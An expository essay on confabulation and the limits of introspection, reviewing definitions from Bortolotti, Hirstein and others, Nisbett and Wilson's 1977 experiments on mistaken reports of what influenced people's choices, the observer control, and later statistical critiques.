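# Confabulated reasons for choices, and what they imply for trusting our sense of our own reasoning

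## What it is to confabulate a reason

To confabulate is to sincerely give an answer without adequate grounds for it. Patients with damaged memories do it, and many psychologists and philosophers hold that healthy people also do it when they explain their own choices. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a company director who is asked why she hired Tim instead of Arya. She answers that Tim presented himself more confidently and had more relevant work experience. But Arya performed just as well and had just as much experience on her CV. A bias against candidates like Arya decided the choice, and the director is unaware of it. She believes her answer, and most people who heard it would accept it.

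The director is fictional, so Bortolotti can stipulate what caused the decision. Nobody could identify the cause from a single real appointment. The evidence on confabulation therefore comes largely from experiments in which the researcher controls the cause, and from neurological patients about whom the investigator knows something the patient does not.

Such cases matter because a person explaining a choice usually feels that she is reporting something she watched, not offering a hypothesis about herself. She seems to remember comparing the CVs, weighing the interviews and forming a preference. If that feeling comes with wrong answers as well as right ones, it is weaker evidence than it seems about how she reasoned. How much weaker depends on how much more often it comes with right answers, which is an empirical question. Social scientists have long relied on such answers. *Telling More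 Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic article on the subject, lists surveys that asked people why they preferred a candidate or a detergent, why they married or divorced, and why they moved house. Philosophers rely on such answers too, for instance when they conclude that general intelligence is neutral between goals because their own reasoning feels as if it could serve any goal.

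### The definition

Bortolotti quotes a definition from Max Coltheart and Martha Turner's *Confabulation and delusion* (2009). They begin with five very different examples and argue that all are confabulation, so they need a definition that does not depend on any one illness. Their definition has four conditions. Someone asks a person a question, typically why she did or believes something. She does not know the answer or has no access to it. She answers anyway, when she could have said "I don't know". And she does not intend to deceive the questioner.

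The condition about access covers several situations, which Bortolotti separates using a classification by Sullivan-Bissett. Sometimes the information is unavailable to the person. A shopper who has never heard that an item's position on a table can affect choices cannot cite it. Sometimes the person has a motive for rejecting the information. The director might learn about implicit bias at a training workshop but refuse to apply the lesson to herself because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. Her refusal is close to self-deception, so the boundary of confabulation is less sharp here than the definition suggests. And sometimes a person has the relevant fact but dismisses it because it seems too silly to have been the cause.

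According to Bortolotti, people in this position don't admit that they don't know because they are unaware of their ignorance, and the answer that comes to mind often sounds more believable than the truth would. Softness, for example, seems a more plausible reason for picking a garment than its being on the right. Bortolotti adds that giving a reason, even an ill-grounded one, supports a person's sense of herself as a competent agent who does things for good reasons, in a way that saying "I don't know" does not. Coltheart has suggested that confabulation comes more broadly from a general drive to find causal explanations, which usually serves people well but occasionally produces a wrong explanation.

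### Lies, mistakes and guesses

Unlike a liar, who says what he believes to be untrue or unfounded, a confabulator believes what he says, but listeners may not notice the difference. *Confabulation*, in Psychiatric Times, describes a 73-year-old nursing-home resident, formerly a well-liked businessman, whose memory had been poor since a ruptured aneurysm caused a stroke. He told stories about the staff that no evidence supported. The aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker" and thought he was making mischief deliberately.

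The psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying", which captures the speaker's sincerity but is too loose as a definition. Hirstein (2009), in the *Introduction* to a collection of papers on confabulation, points out that "a false claim without intent to deceive" would include every honest mistake.

Bortolotti uses two imaginary shoppers to separate confabulation from ordinary error. In a set-up borrowed from one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, both choose the pair on the far right from four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did think it was the brightest and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings, but her causal report (her statement of what influenced her choice) is accurate. Only Roberto confabulates, because he chose the pair for its position and came to believe it was the brightest only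 when he explained his choice.

We therefore cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether it is a confabulation. Bortolotti concedes that some real participants may be like Sylvia, since an item's position could perhaps make it look brighter or feel softer, but she thinks Roberto's case is more likely. Even if position did have this effect, Sylvia would not know why the right-hand pair looked brighter to her.

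Coltheart and Turner's four conditions, read strictly, do not exclude guessing. Someone who says "I suppose it was the colour", knowing that she is guessing, lacks the answer, gives one anyway and deceives nobody. Coltheart and Turner do not mean to include her. On Bortolotti's account of their view, people who confabulate accept their own answers as true. Hirstein includes this requirement in his definition, which has six conditions: the person makes a claim; she believes it; the thought behind it is ill-grounded; she does not know that it is ill-grounded; she should know; and she is confident of the claim. His definition excludes a conscious guesser because she knows her grounds are thin and has little or no confidence in her answer.

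The requirement that the person *should* know comes from clinical cases. Hirstein means that the person would not make the claim if the processes that check memories and perceptions were working properly. The requirement fits a healthy shopper badly, because nothing in her brain has broken down and ordinary self-checking might never reveal the influence of position. Bortolotti leaves it out of her necessary features for everyday confabulation, which are ignorance of some of the key causes and an ill-grounded claim about them. She adds that the speaker often, but not always, goes on to adopt further unsupported beliefs, as when the director comes to think that Arya was less confident than Tim.

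None of these lists includes falsehood, and Hirstein illustrates why with a patient who has severe amnesia. When someone asks him what day it is, he says Tuesday, and he is right. But he answered the same question wrongly the previous four times, and he has no more to go on now than he had then. If we called the four wrong answers confabulation and the fifth knowledge, the classification would depend on what day it happened to be. The defect is in how he arrives at his answers, and it remains when he happens to be right.

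Not all philosophers agree that confabulation should be defined by poor grounds instead of falsehood. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, writes only about memory and argues that a genuine memory can be ill-grounded and a confabulated one well-grounded. On his account, a memory is confabulated when what the person seems to remember does not causally depend in the proper way on how she represented the past event. Applied to reasons, his proposal suggests asking whether a person's report of what caused a choice would have been different if the actual cause had been different. Roberto's report would presumably have been the same, praising the brightness of whichever pair lay on the right.

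Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, find that no existing epistemic definition gives sufficient conditions for confabulation. A working definition can still cover the cases relevant here: a confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded answer from a speaker who lacks access to the true one.

### From memory patients to healthy people

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients in 1889, according to Psychiatric Times. Hirstein traces the word to the German-speaking neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who in the early 1900s wrote of *Konfabulationen* in patients with what is now called Korsakoff's amnesia. When asked what they had done the day before, these patients recounted events that had never happened or had happened long ago.

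A patient whom Bortolotti calls Henry has impaired memory from frontal brain damage. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but then says that he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he replies, falsely, that they are adopted. This answer reconciles his earlier claims, and it is sensible given the information he still has. Most clinical confabulations are plausible in this way. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan and told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to be admitted to the neurology department. He said that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist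 suspected nothing.

During the twentieth century, the term spread to patients whose memories were sound. Hirstein partly credits the neurologist Norman Geschwind, who in 1965 used "confabulatory" to describe a confused patient naming objects held in his hand. The term came to cover paralysed patients who deny their paralysis and say that arthritis is keeping the arm still, blind patients who insist that they can see, and patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers later applied it to healthy people too. *Confabulation and conversation* (Coltheart, 2017) defends this wider use against definitions, such as Berlyne's, that limit confabulation to amnesia.

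The wider use of the word covers both patients and healthy people, but a finding about one group does not necessarily apply to the other. For the clinical cases, Hirstein proposes two faults, one in a system that supplies memories or perceptions and another in the frontal processes that ought to catch its errors. In support, he notes that patients with damage only to the rear parts of the memory system freely admit that they cannot remember. Neither the director nor Roberto has this double damage. Bortolotti and Cox observe that the impairments behind confabulation probably differ in their neural basis from one condition to another, and that no single theory explains them all. Patients and healthy people share the outward form of the behaviour, which is to give a plausible answer in place of missing knowledge.

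### What thinking produces and how it works

Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson borrow this example from the psychologist George Miller to distinguish the product of thinking, which reaches consciousness, from the process that produced it, which in this case plainly does not.

The products of thought are easy to confuse with the process that produces them. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he knew exactly how he had retrieved the name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's surname is itself an intermediate product, and how it came to mind is just as obscure. A person can truthfully report a series of intermediate products and still say little about how each led to the next.

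People readily admit this about memory, but they talk fluently about the process behind their choices and judgements, and whether they are entitled to is disputed. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know a great deal about their own minds, including their personal history, what they are attending to and what they are feeling. They suggest that this knowledge makes it easy for people to believe they can also observe their mental processes. Bortolotti similarly holds that Roberto knows which stockings he chose and that he prefers them, and is ignorant only of what produced the preference. Other philosophers go further. She cites Peter Carruthers, who holds that people attribute mental states to themselves by interpretation, as they do to others.

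### What caused a choice and what speaks for it

Someone who asks why a person made a choice may want a cause or a justification. Bortolotti imagines another shopper, Freya, who picks one of several different nightgowns because it lies to her right, but says she picked it because it is softer than the others. The nightgown really is softer, so its softness is a justifying reason, meaning that it counts in favour of the choice whether or not it helped cause it. Freya is still wrong about the cause, and nobody could discover her error by inspecting the nightgowns.

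Some people may not be trying to name a cause. Swati, in the same series of examples, takes "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to defend her choice, and offers the best defence she can think of, which is that her pair is brighter. Her defence fails because the stockings are identical, but this is not evidence about whether she can detect the causes of her own behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how many of the answers given in experiments are like Swati's.

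### Observing one's mind and inferring what it did

Suppose a stranger walks up to a woman, hits her and walks away. Asked later whether she likes him, she says no, because he hit her. She is surely right. Nisbett and Wilson use this case to show that a correct causal report need not come from looking inward. Anyone who saw the blow could have given the same explanation, because everyone knows that people dislike those who hit them. A general belief like this, about what usually produces a given response, is a causal theory, and a person can apply it to herself as easily as to a neighbour. Introspective access is a way of knowing one's own mental states or processes that other people do not have. The woman's answer is not evidence of such access, since she would give the same answer without it.

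Nisbett and Wilson hold that people's reports of what caused their behavior always rest on theories about causes, and that the accurate reports are accurate because the theory happens to fit. They admit that it does not feel that way. They suggest that people feel certain when the possible causes are few, easy to notice, plausible, and known to have gone with the same outcome before. All of these conditions can hold even when the cause a person names had no effect. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should be very sure of a conspicuous and plausible cause that did nothing, and less sure of a real one that is obscure or sounds far-fetched.

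## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on reported causes

By the mid-1970s several cognitive psychologists, including George Miller, had proposed that people cannot observe their own thinking. They were extrapolating from research on perception and memory, where the point is easy to accept because nobody can report how much they relied on converging lines to judge a distance. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that none of these writers cited any data on choosing, judging or solving problems, and they wrote their 1977 article to provide some.

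Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice, and sometimes they cannot even report that the stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that any thinking took place. Second, people may answer from causal theories, and third, their answers are right when the theory happens to fit. An experiment can test the claim about accuracy directly, but testing the claims about where the answers come from also requires a comparison with outsiders who never made the judgement.

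In most of the studies below, the researcher varied one feature of a situation, so that only some participants encountered it. If the groups then responded differently, the feature had an effect, at least on average. The researcher also asked participants whether the feature had influenced them and compared their answers with the measured effect.

### Influences that people denied

In the oldest of these experiments, from 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and after each one Maier asked for another. Most didn't think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After a participant had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually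 set a cord in motion as he wandered about the room. The participant typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked people how the idea had come to them, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these people had observed the hint's effect, because of what happened when Maier added a decoy. Before giving some participants the real hint, he twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint. All of these participants said that the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. The people who named the right hint may likewise have picked the most likely cause they could remember, which was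 the true one when there was no decoy.

Nisbett had found something similar in an earlier experiment with Stanley Schachter, in which participants took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are also symptoms of shock. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably did reason that way, though they themselves had not.

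Nisbett and Wilson argue that even if their hypothesis was wrong and the participants were right to reject it, the participants' reports still left out the cause. Whatever the mental process was, something about the pill and its description made the difference between the groups, and hardly anyone mentioned it.

In other studies, people overlooked the change in themselves as well as its cause. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing, which meant transporting children between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups with others who shared their view. Each group also included a confederate of the experimenters, who had persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their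 original opinion, reminding them that the answers could be checked. The students who had switched to opposing busing remembered having been against it all along, and more strongly than the students who really had opposed it remembered being. No one reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Students in a control group recalled their original opinions accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves list weaknesses in these older findings. Many of the experiments relied on deception, and deceived people may make mistakes that they would not make in ordinary life. Maier's puzzle was spatial, and spatial reasoning may be hard to put into words. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, and that they firmly deny being influenced by those witnesses. But few people would want to admit that something so trivial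 had kept them from helping.

Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small studies using everyday judgements, little deception, and stimuli that participants plainly knew about. They admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but say they were bad at finding them. Most of the stimuli they expected to influence participants had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did. Their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes the participants' errors harder to dismiss as the product of clever selection, but because the situations were hand-picked, we cannot use the results to estimate how often people are wrong about their choices in general.

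In one study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then took a word-association test. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, should be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such pairs raised the frequency of their target answers, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

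The students were wrong to leave out the word pair, but the explanations they gave were not all mistaken. If 10% of students name Tide without any prompting, about half of those who named it after learning the word pair would have done so anyway, and for them their mother's use of Tide may well be the right explanation. Even for the others, the prompt could hardly have worked if they had never heard of the brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient, and that participants may have been right that something else mattered more.

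When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To test whether the students were detecting a real influence, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. If students were detecting it, the ratio should have stayed near 100%. It varied by word from 0, where nobody noticed a real effect, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

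### Stockings, nightgowns and a Belgian teacher

The study behind Roberto and Sylvia, the two imaginary shoppers, came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence shoppers through the smell of garments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in shops which of several articles was of the best quality. In one version, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both, people chose the right-most article much more often than chance would predict, and with the stockings they preferred it to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the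 interviewer was mad.

Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that the four pairs of stockings drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. Without a position effect, each pair would have drawn about 25%. Position therefore led some people to choose the right-hand pair, but others would have chosen it anyway, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. The stockings are still a cleaner case than the nightgowns, because no real difference in quality could have guided anyone's choice.

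Researchers who repeated the exercise have not always found the same bias. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed results and a study of Californian supermarkets in which shoppers favoured the middle of the shelf. In their own counts in Japan, people again favoured the right when taking chopsticks in a canteen and packaged food in supermarkets. Nisbett and Wilson had guessed that people carry over a habit of shopping around and so put off choosing until the later items. Nakajima and colleagues instead suspect that the bias comes from which hand the shopper uses. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm or the other to influence which hand people used. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those who used the left took 63% from the far left. The shoppers in the 1977 paper gave neither explanation for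 their choices, so the argument about self-knowledge does not depend on which one is correct.

Nisbett and Wilson allow that some shoppers may have suspected that position affected their choice but kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more fundamental, philosophical objection. It distinguishes a decision process from the psychological causes of that process, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. If so, a shopper who misses the effect of position has not misperceived her own decision process.

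Embarrassment is a less obvious explanation of the halo study, because the cause people missed was a respectable one. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology teacher who spoke English with a marked French accent. Half saw him being warm, flexible and respectful of his students. The other half saw him being cold and distrustful, and in this version he gave weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm teacher averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

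He might have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, the experimenters showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. What he said had evidently changed how people saw his appearance and mannerisms, though a silent film cannot rule out a difference in accent.

The experimenters asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the teacher had influenced these ratings, and a majority said no. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said all three had made them like him less. They seem to have reversed cause and effect. In conversation afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. One young woman said, "Before he even began talking, I made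 my judgment about his appearance."

Nisbett and Wilson point out that the students who saw the cold teacher could be partly right, since his accent and manner may really have been unattractive and lowered everyone's opinion of him. But in that case the students who saw the warm teacher were wrong to report, on balance, that these features had made no difference, so either way one group misjudged what had influenced its opinion.

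### Influences that people imagined

Besides overlooking subtle influences, people credited factors that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman, cleaning her house before her mother's visit, accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read the whole episode, while others read it without a passage on the messiness of the baby's crib, a passage describing the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported; the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had affected the impact, mostly by heightening it. Students who had read the shortened versions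 predicted that the missing passages would have had nearly the same effects as readers of those passages reported.

In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. A power saw ran in the corridor for some of them, the projector was out of focus for others, and the rest watched undisturbed. Neither nuisance lowered the ratings of the film. The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked whether they had affected each rating. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Those who had watched the blurred film were more accurate, and only 27% blamed the focus. Nisbett and Wilson call the blurred-film result the only reasonably good accuracy they found in the series.

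People also misjudged how much they had used information. In an unpublished study by Nisbett, Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky, 60 students estimated how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some students first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This moved their estimates strongly towards that participant's behaviour in some experiments and not at all in others, but they reported relying on it moderately in all three.

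These results call for some caution. A passage that leaves the average unchanged might still move some readers and put off others. An experimenter who apologises for a noise and then asks whether it mattered is also practically inviting participants to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenter wanted, and Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data as a whole fail when one allows for such pressures. But the shoppers were also asked directly about position, and nearly all of them said it had no effect. Plausibility, rather than willingness to oblige, explains why people accept the noise as an influence and reject the position, because they already believe that noise spoils a film but have no such belief about where stockings lie on a table.

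### Where the answers come from

Suppose someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and settled on a plausible answer, that they do so when they like the other guests. He then quickly checked this answer against his private information, confirming that his worst enemies were not there. To him, it may feel as if he looked back over the evening and found the cause. The check gives him an advantage over a stranger, who would not recognise his enemies, but it does not let him observe the guests causing his enjoyment.

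On this account, a person asked a "why" question considers what kind of response she is explaining, looks for something in the situation that seems like the kind of thing that would produce it, and gives the best fit as her answer. Nisbett and Wilson compare this with a shortcut that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in judgements of probability, where people decide whether a man is a librarian by how closely he resembles their picture of one. Similarly, a twirling weight seems to explain better than a moving cord why someone thought of a pendulum, because it looks more like one.

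Some causal theories are explicit rules, as when a driver says that she stopped because the light was changing. Others are implicit in a culture, such as the belief that people are pleased to be given flowers. People also form theories from their own observations, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he plays badly. Nisbett and Wilson are wary of this last source, because Loren and Jean Chapman's research on clinical judgement had shown that people overlook strong correlations they have no theory to expect, and see nonexistent ones that their theories predict. When no existing theory applies, people can invent one by looking for a stimulus whose associations match those of the response.

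Most of these theories may well be true. A familiar brand does come to mind more easily, and worry does keep people awake. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people typically go wrong by applying a sound generalisation to a case that had a different cause.

This account does not require people to have a motive for not knowing. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) contrast it with the Freudian view, in which people push painful material out of consciousness and could recover it if they no longer had a reason to suppress it. They hold that much mental processing is inaccessible because of how the mind is built, and that introspection cannot reveal it.

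### Nisbett and Bellows, and the observer control

If participants answer from general beliefs, then anyone who shares those beliefs should give the same answers without having made the judgement. Nisbett and Wilson's article reports an experiment that Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed to test this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Each of four details appeared in some files but not others: the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her later, while others expected to meet a different applicant. The details occurred in every combination, so the researchers could separate the effect of each from the rest.

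Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic to clients' problems, and flexible with clients the applicant would be. The reader then rated how far each factor had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions in the abstract, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for her.

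Nisbett and Bellows expected readers to report accurately what influenced their judgements of intelligence, because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of it. They expected less accurate reports for the other judgements. Earlier research had shown, for instance, that people rate someone more favourably because they are about to meet her, a reason few would think of. Nisbett and Bellows measured each factor's true effect as the difference between the average ratings with and without it, then correlated these effects with both the readers' reports and the observers' predictions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

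| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98 between their predictions and the true effects. For the other three judgements, the correlation between the readers' reports and the true effects was close to zero or slightly negative, and the observers did about equally badly.

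Readers and observers could have agreed about intelligence without using the same method. If the readers had introspected and the observers had guessed well, both would have come close to the truth and therefore to each other. Their agreement about liking is stronger evidence of a common method, because the two groups' answers correlated at .89 even though the readers' reports bore no useful relation to the facts. Two independent methods would be unlikely to produce the same mistakes, but shared beliefs about what makes people likeable easily could. These figures compare group averages over five factors, so they cannot show whether an individual reader knew something about her own judgement that set it apart from the average.

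Psychologists had treated a correct report as proof of awareness. By that standard, the readers were aware of what shaped their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, who had made no such judgements and had nothing to be aware of. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose comparing a report with the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation and the response. Under this comparison, the observer control, a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the observer's guess.

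An accurate report of one's own reasoning may come from general knowledge rather than introspection. In earlier studies that seem to favour introspection, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how heavily they weighed various indicators, and their statements matched their actual judgements at least to some degree. But they had studied formal rules for weighing those indicators, and could perhaps have stated the same weights before seeing a single case. Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking a stockbroker what weights he thinks his neighbouring stockbroker uses. If his answer predicts his own decisions as well as his self-report does, the self-report is no evidence that he has observed himself deciding.

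Comparing participants with observers can mislead in both directions. If observers do as well as participants, introspective access is not needed to explain the participants' accuracy, but participants might still have access and gain no accuracy from it. Adair and Spinner object for a related reason to treating the similarity of the two groups as evidence that access is missing. If participants do better, the reason may be private knowledge other than introspective access. A man who knows that he hates being slapped on the back can explain his dislike of a stranger better than an onlooker can, and he may also know what he was attending to or trying to do. Observers from another subculture are also at a disadvantage. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, an 18-year-old enjoys a party because of its loud band, but a 40-year-old would expect the band to ruin it. A fair test needs observers who share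 the participants' beliefs, and it has to allow for what participants know about their own history and intentions.

### When reports should be right

On this theory, people should identify the real influence correctly when it comes readily to mind, when it is a plausible cause of the response, and when there are few other plausible factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson use this to explain results that had been taken as evidence for self-knowledge. In experiments on verbal conditioning, an experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" whenever a participant used, say, a plural noun, and participants began to use more of them. Careful questioning showed that those who learned could say what had influenced them. But the murmur was practically the only thing that happened in the room, and approval is a familiar reason for doing more of something. When two other researchers disguised the link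 by letting each participant believe he was running the experiment, participants no longer reported it.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to often misidentify causes when a real influence seems too small or odd to matter, such as the order in which they see things, an item's position, or its contrast with whatever came just before. They also expect people to overlook things that did not happen. Someone may correctly sense that a colleague dislikes her from the fact that he has never been friendly, but justify the impression by citing a remark of his that had no influence on it. People should cite words more readily than tone of voice or posture, because words are easier to remember and describe. People also look for causes as large as their effects. Insomniacs whom Nisbett had interviewed in an earlier study blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours.

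People's explanations should become less accurate with time. In nearly all the experiments, participants answered within minutes or even seconds, while they still remembered what had been in front of them. Later they may forget the real influence or remember one that was never there, and Nisbett and Wilson expect their explanations to become more stereotyped. If that is right, a person explaining long afterwards why she married or changed career is less likely to identify the real causes than any of the shoppers were.

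### Why it does not feel like guessing

Explaining our own behavior doesn't feel like estimating what is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson think this is partly because people confuse the products of thinking with the process. The professor in Maier's laboratory very likely did picture monkeys, and the image may even have helped. But he could not have said where it came from, or how it led him to the weight and the cord. People can also sometimes correct outsiders because they know private facts of this sort, and each success encourages them to believe that they can see causes as well.

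Experience rarely corrects people's belief that they know what causes their own behavior and feelings. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some in his life, and may even take his sleeplessness as proof of it. If he sleeps soundly during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him. A shopper never sees which stockings she would have chosen if they had been laid out in a different order. Nisbett and Wilson add that people have a motive to keep the belief, because it is frightening to think that a well-informed outsider might understand their minds as well as they do themselves.

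Nisbett and Wilson do not claim to have shown that accurate introspection is impossible. They write that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a decision, warning them to attend to their thinking, or training them to observe it. They did not try these procedures, which they thought theoretically interesting but too remote from ordinary life to bear on it. Their experiments tested untrained people who answered a question shortly after the event, and they conclude that any access such people have to their own thinking is too weak to produce accurate reports of what influenced them. The stronger claim, that even correct reports owe nothing to introspection, rests mainly on the finding that observers are equally accurate. It would be in doubt if participants were reliably more accurate than observers who shared their beliefs.

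## Whether people have introspective access to how they chose

Sceptics about self-knowledge draw an argument from the 1977 experiments that runs roughly like this:

1. People's reports of what influenced their choices are often wrong.
2. Outsiders who know only the situation do about as well, and make the same mistakes.
3. So people explaining their own choices do what the outsiders do, which is apply general beliefs. Their reports do not come from introspection, even when they are right.

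The conclusion is much stronger than the claim that people sometimes get their reasons wrong. It also does not strictly follow from the premises, since people could have access that does not make them more accurate. Sceptics argue that shared beliefs are enough to explain the match. Critics reply that the experimenters' statistics could not have detected an insider's advantage, that some of the supposedly wrong reports were not wrong, and that the questions invited guesswork. Until recently, few critics had data showing that insiders clearly did better on ordinary choices.

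### Insight that disappears in an average

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not fail a test, because a wrong report was taken to show a lack of access and a right one to show only that the person's causal theory happened to fit. MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983) describes a similar objection by Smith and Miller to the distinction between mental products and processes. Unless someone defines the two in advance, a sceptic can call whatever people report correctly a product and whatever they get wrong a process. The observer control partly answers the first objection, because it gives the theory a way to fail.

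Smith and Miller's statistical objection is harder to answer. Nisbett and Bellows had compared only the averages of the readers' ratings and reports, which can hide accurate individual reports. Suppose Anna and Ben each read many files and rate how much they like each applicant. An excellent academic record raises Anna's rating by two points, and spilling coffee on the interviewer's desk lowers it by two. Ben finds brilliance off-putting and clumsiness endearing, so his ratings move by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Both correctly report how these details affect their own ratings. Carla, who has met neither of them, guesses that neither detail makes any difference.

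| | Academic record | Spilled coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: true effect and report | +2 | −2 |
| Ben: true effect and report | −2 | +2 |
| Average true effect | 0 | 0 |
| Average report | 0 | 0 |
| Carla's guess | 0 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are exactly right about themselves, while Carla is two points off about each of them on both details. She seems to know as much as they do only because her guesses match the average effects perfectly. If the researcher had asked how strong each influence was but not its direction, Anna and Ben would have looked worse than Carla, because both would have reported a strong influence even though the average rating didn't change.

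In the real experiment each reader saw only one file, so nobody could measure how much a particular detail had changed her rating. Smith and Miller obtained the data and instead compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. According to MacCoun, readers who called a detail influential tended to have ratings above the average for that detail. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence of introspective access.

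A sceptic can explain these correlations without introspection. A reader who remembers giving the applicant a high rating can infer that the favourable details probably helped, and an outsider who saw the rating could infer the same. To rule this out, a study would have to show observers how each reader responded, which Nisbett and Bellows did not do.

Several critics, including Smith and Miller, also thought it unreasonable to expect people to detect the effect of something they had met in only one form. The students who watched the warm Belgian teacher never saw the cold one, and even the researchers could find the effect of his warmth only by comparing the two groups. According to MacCoun, Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that in everyday life, too, we meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never two who are otherwise identical, and we still think we know why we like him. They added that people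 who judge many cases in a row can learn what influences them by watching their own responses, as an outsider would. Their reply is a good defence of the experiments as tests of people's everyday confidence that they know their reasons. It gives less support to the claim that people lack access to their thinking, since a person could follow her own thinking closely and still not know how she would have reacted to a different teacher.

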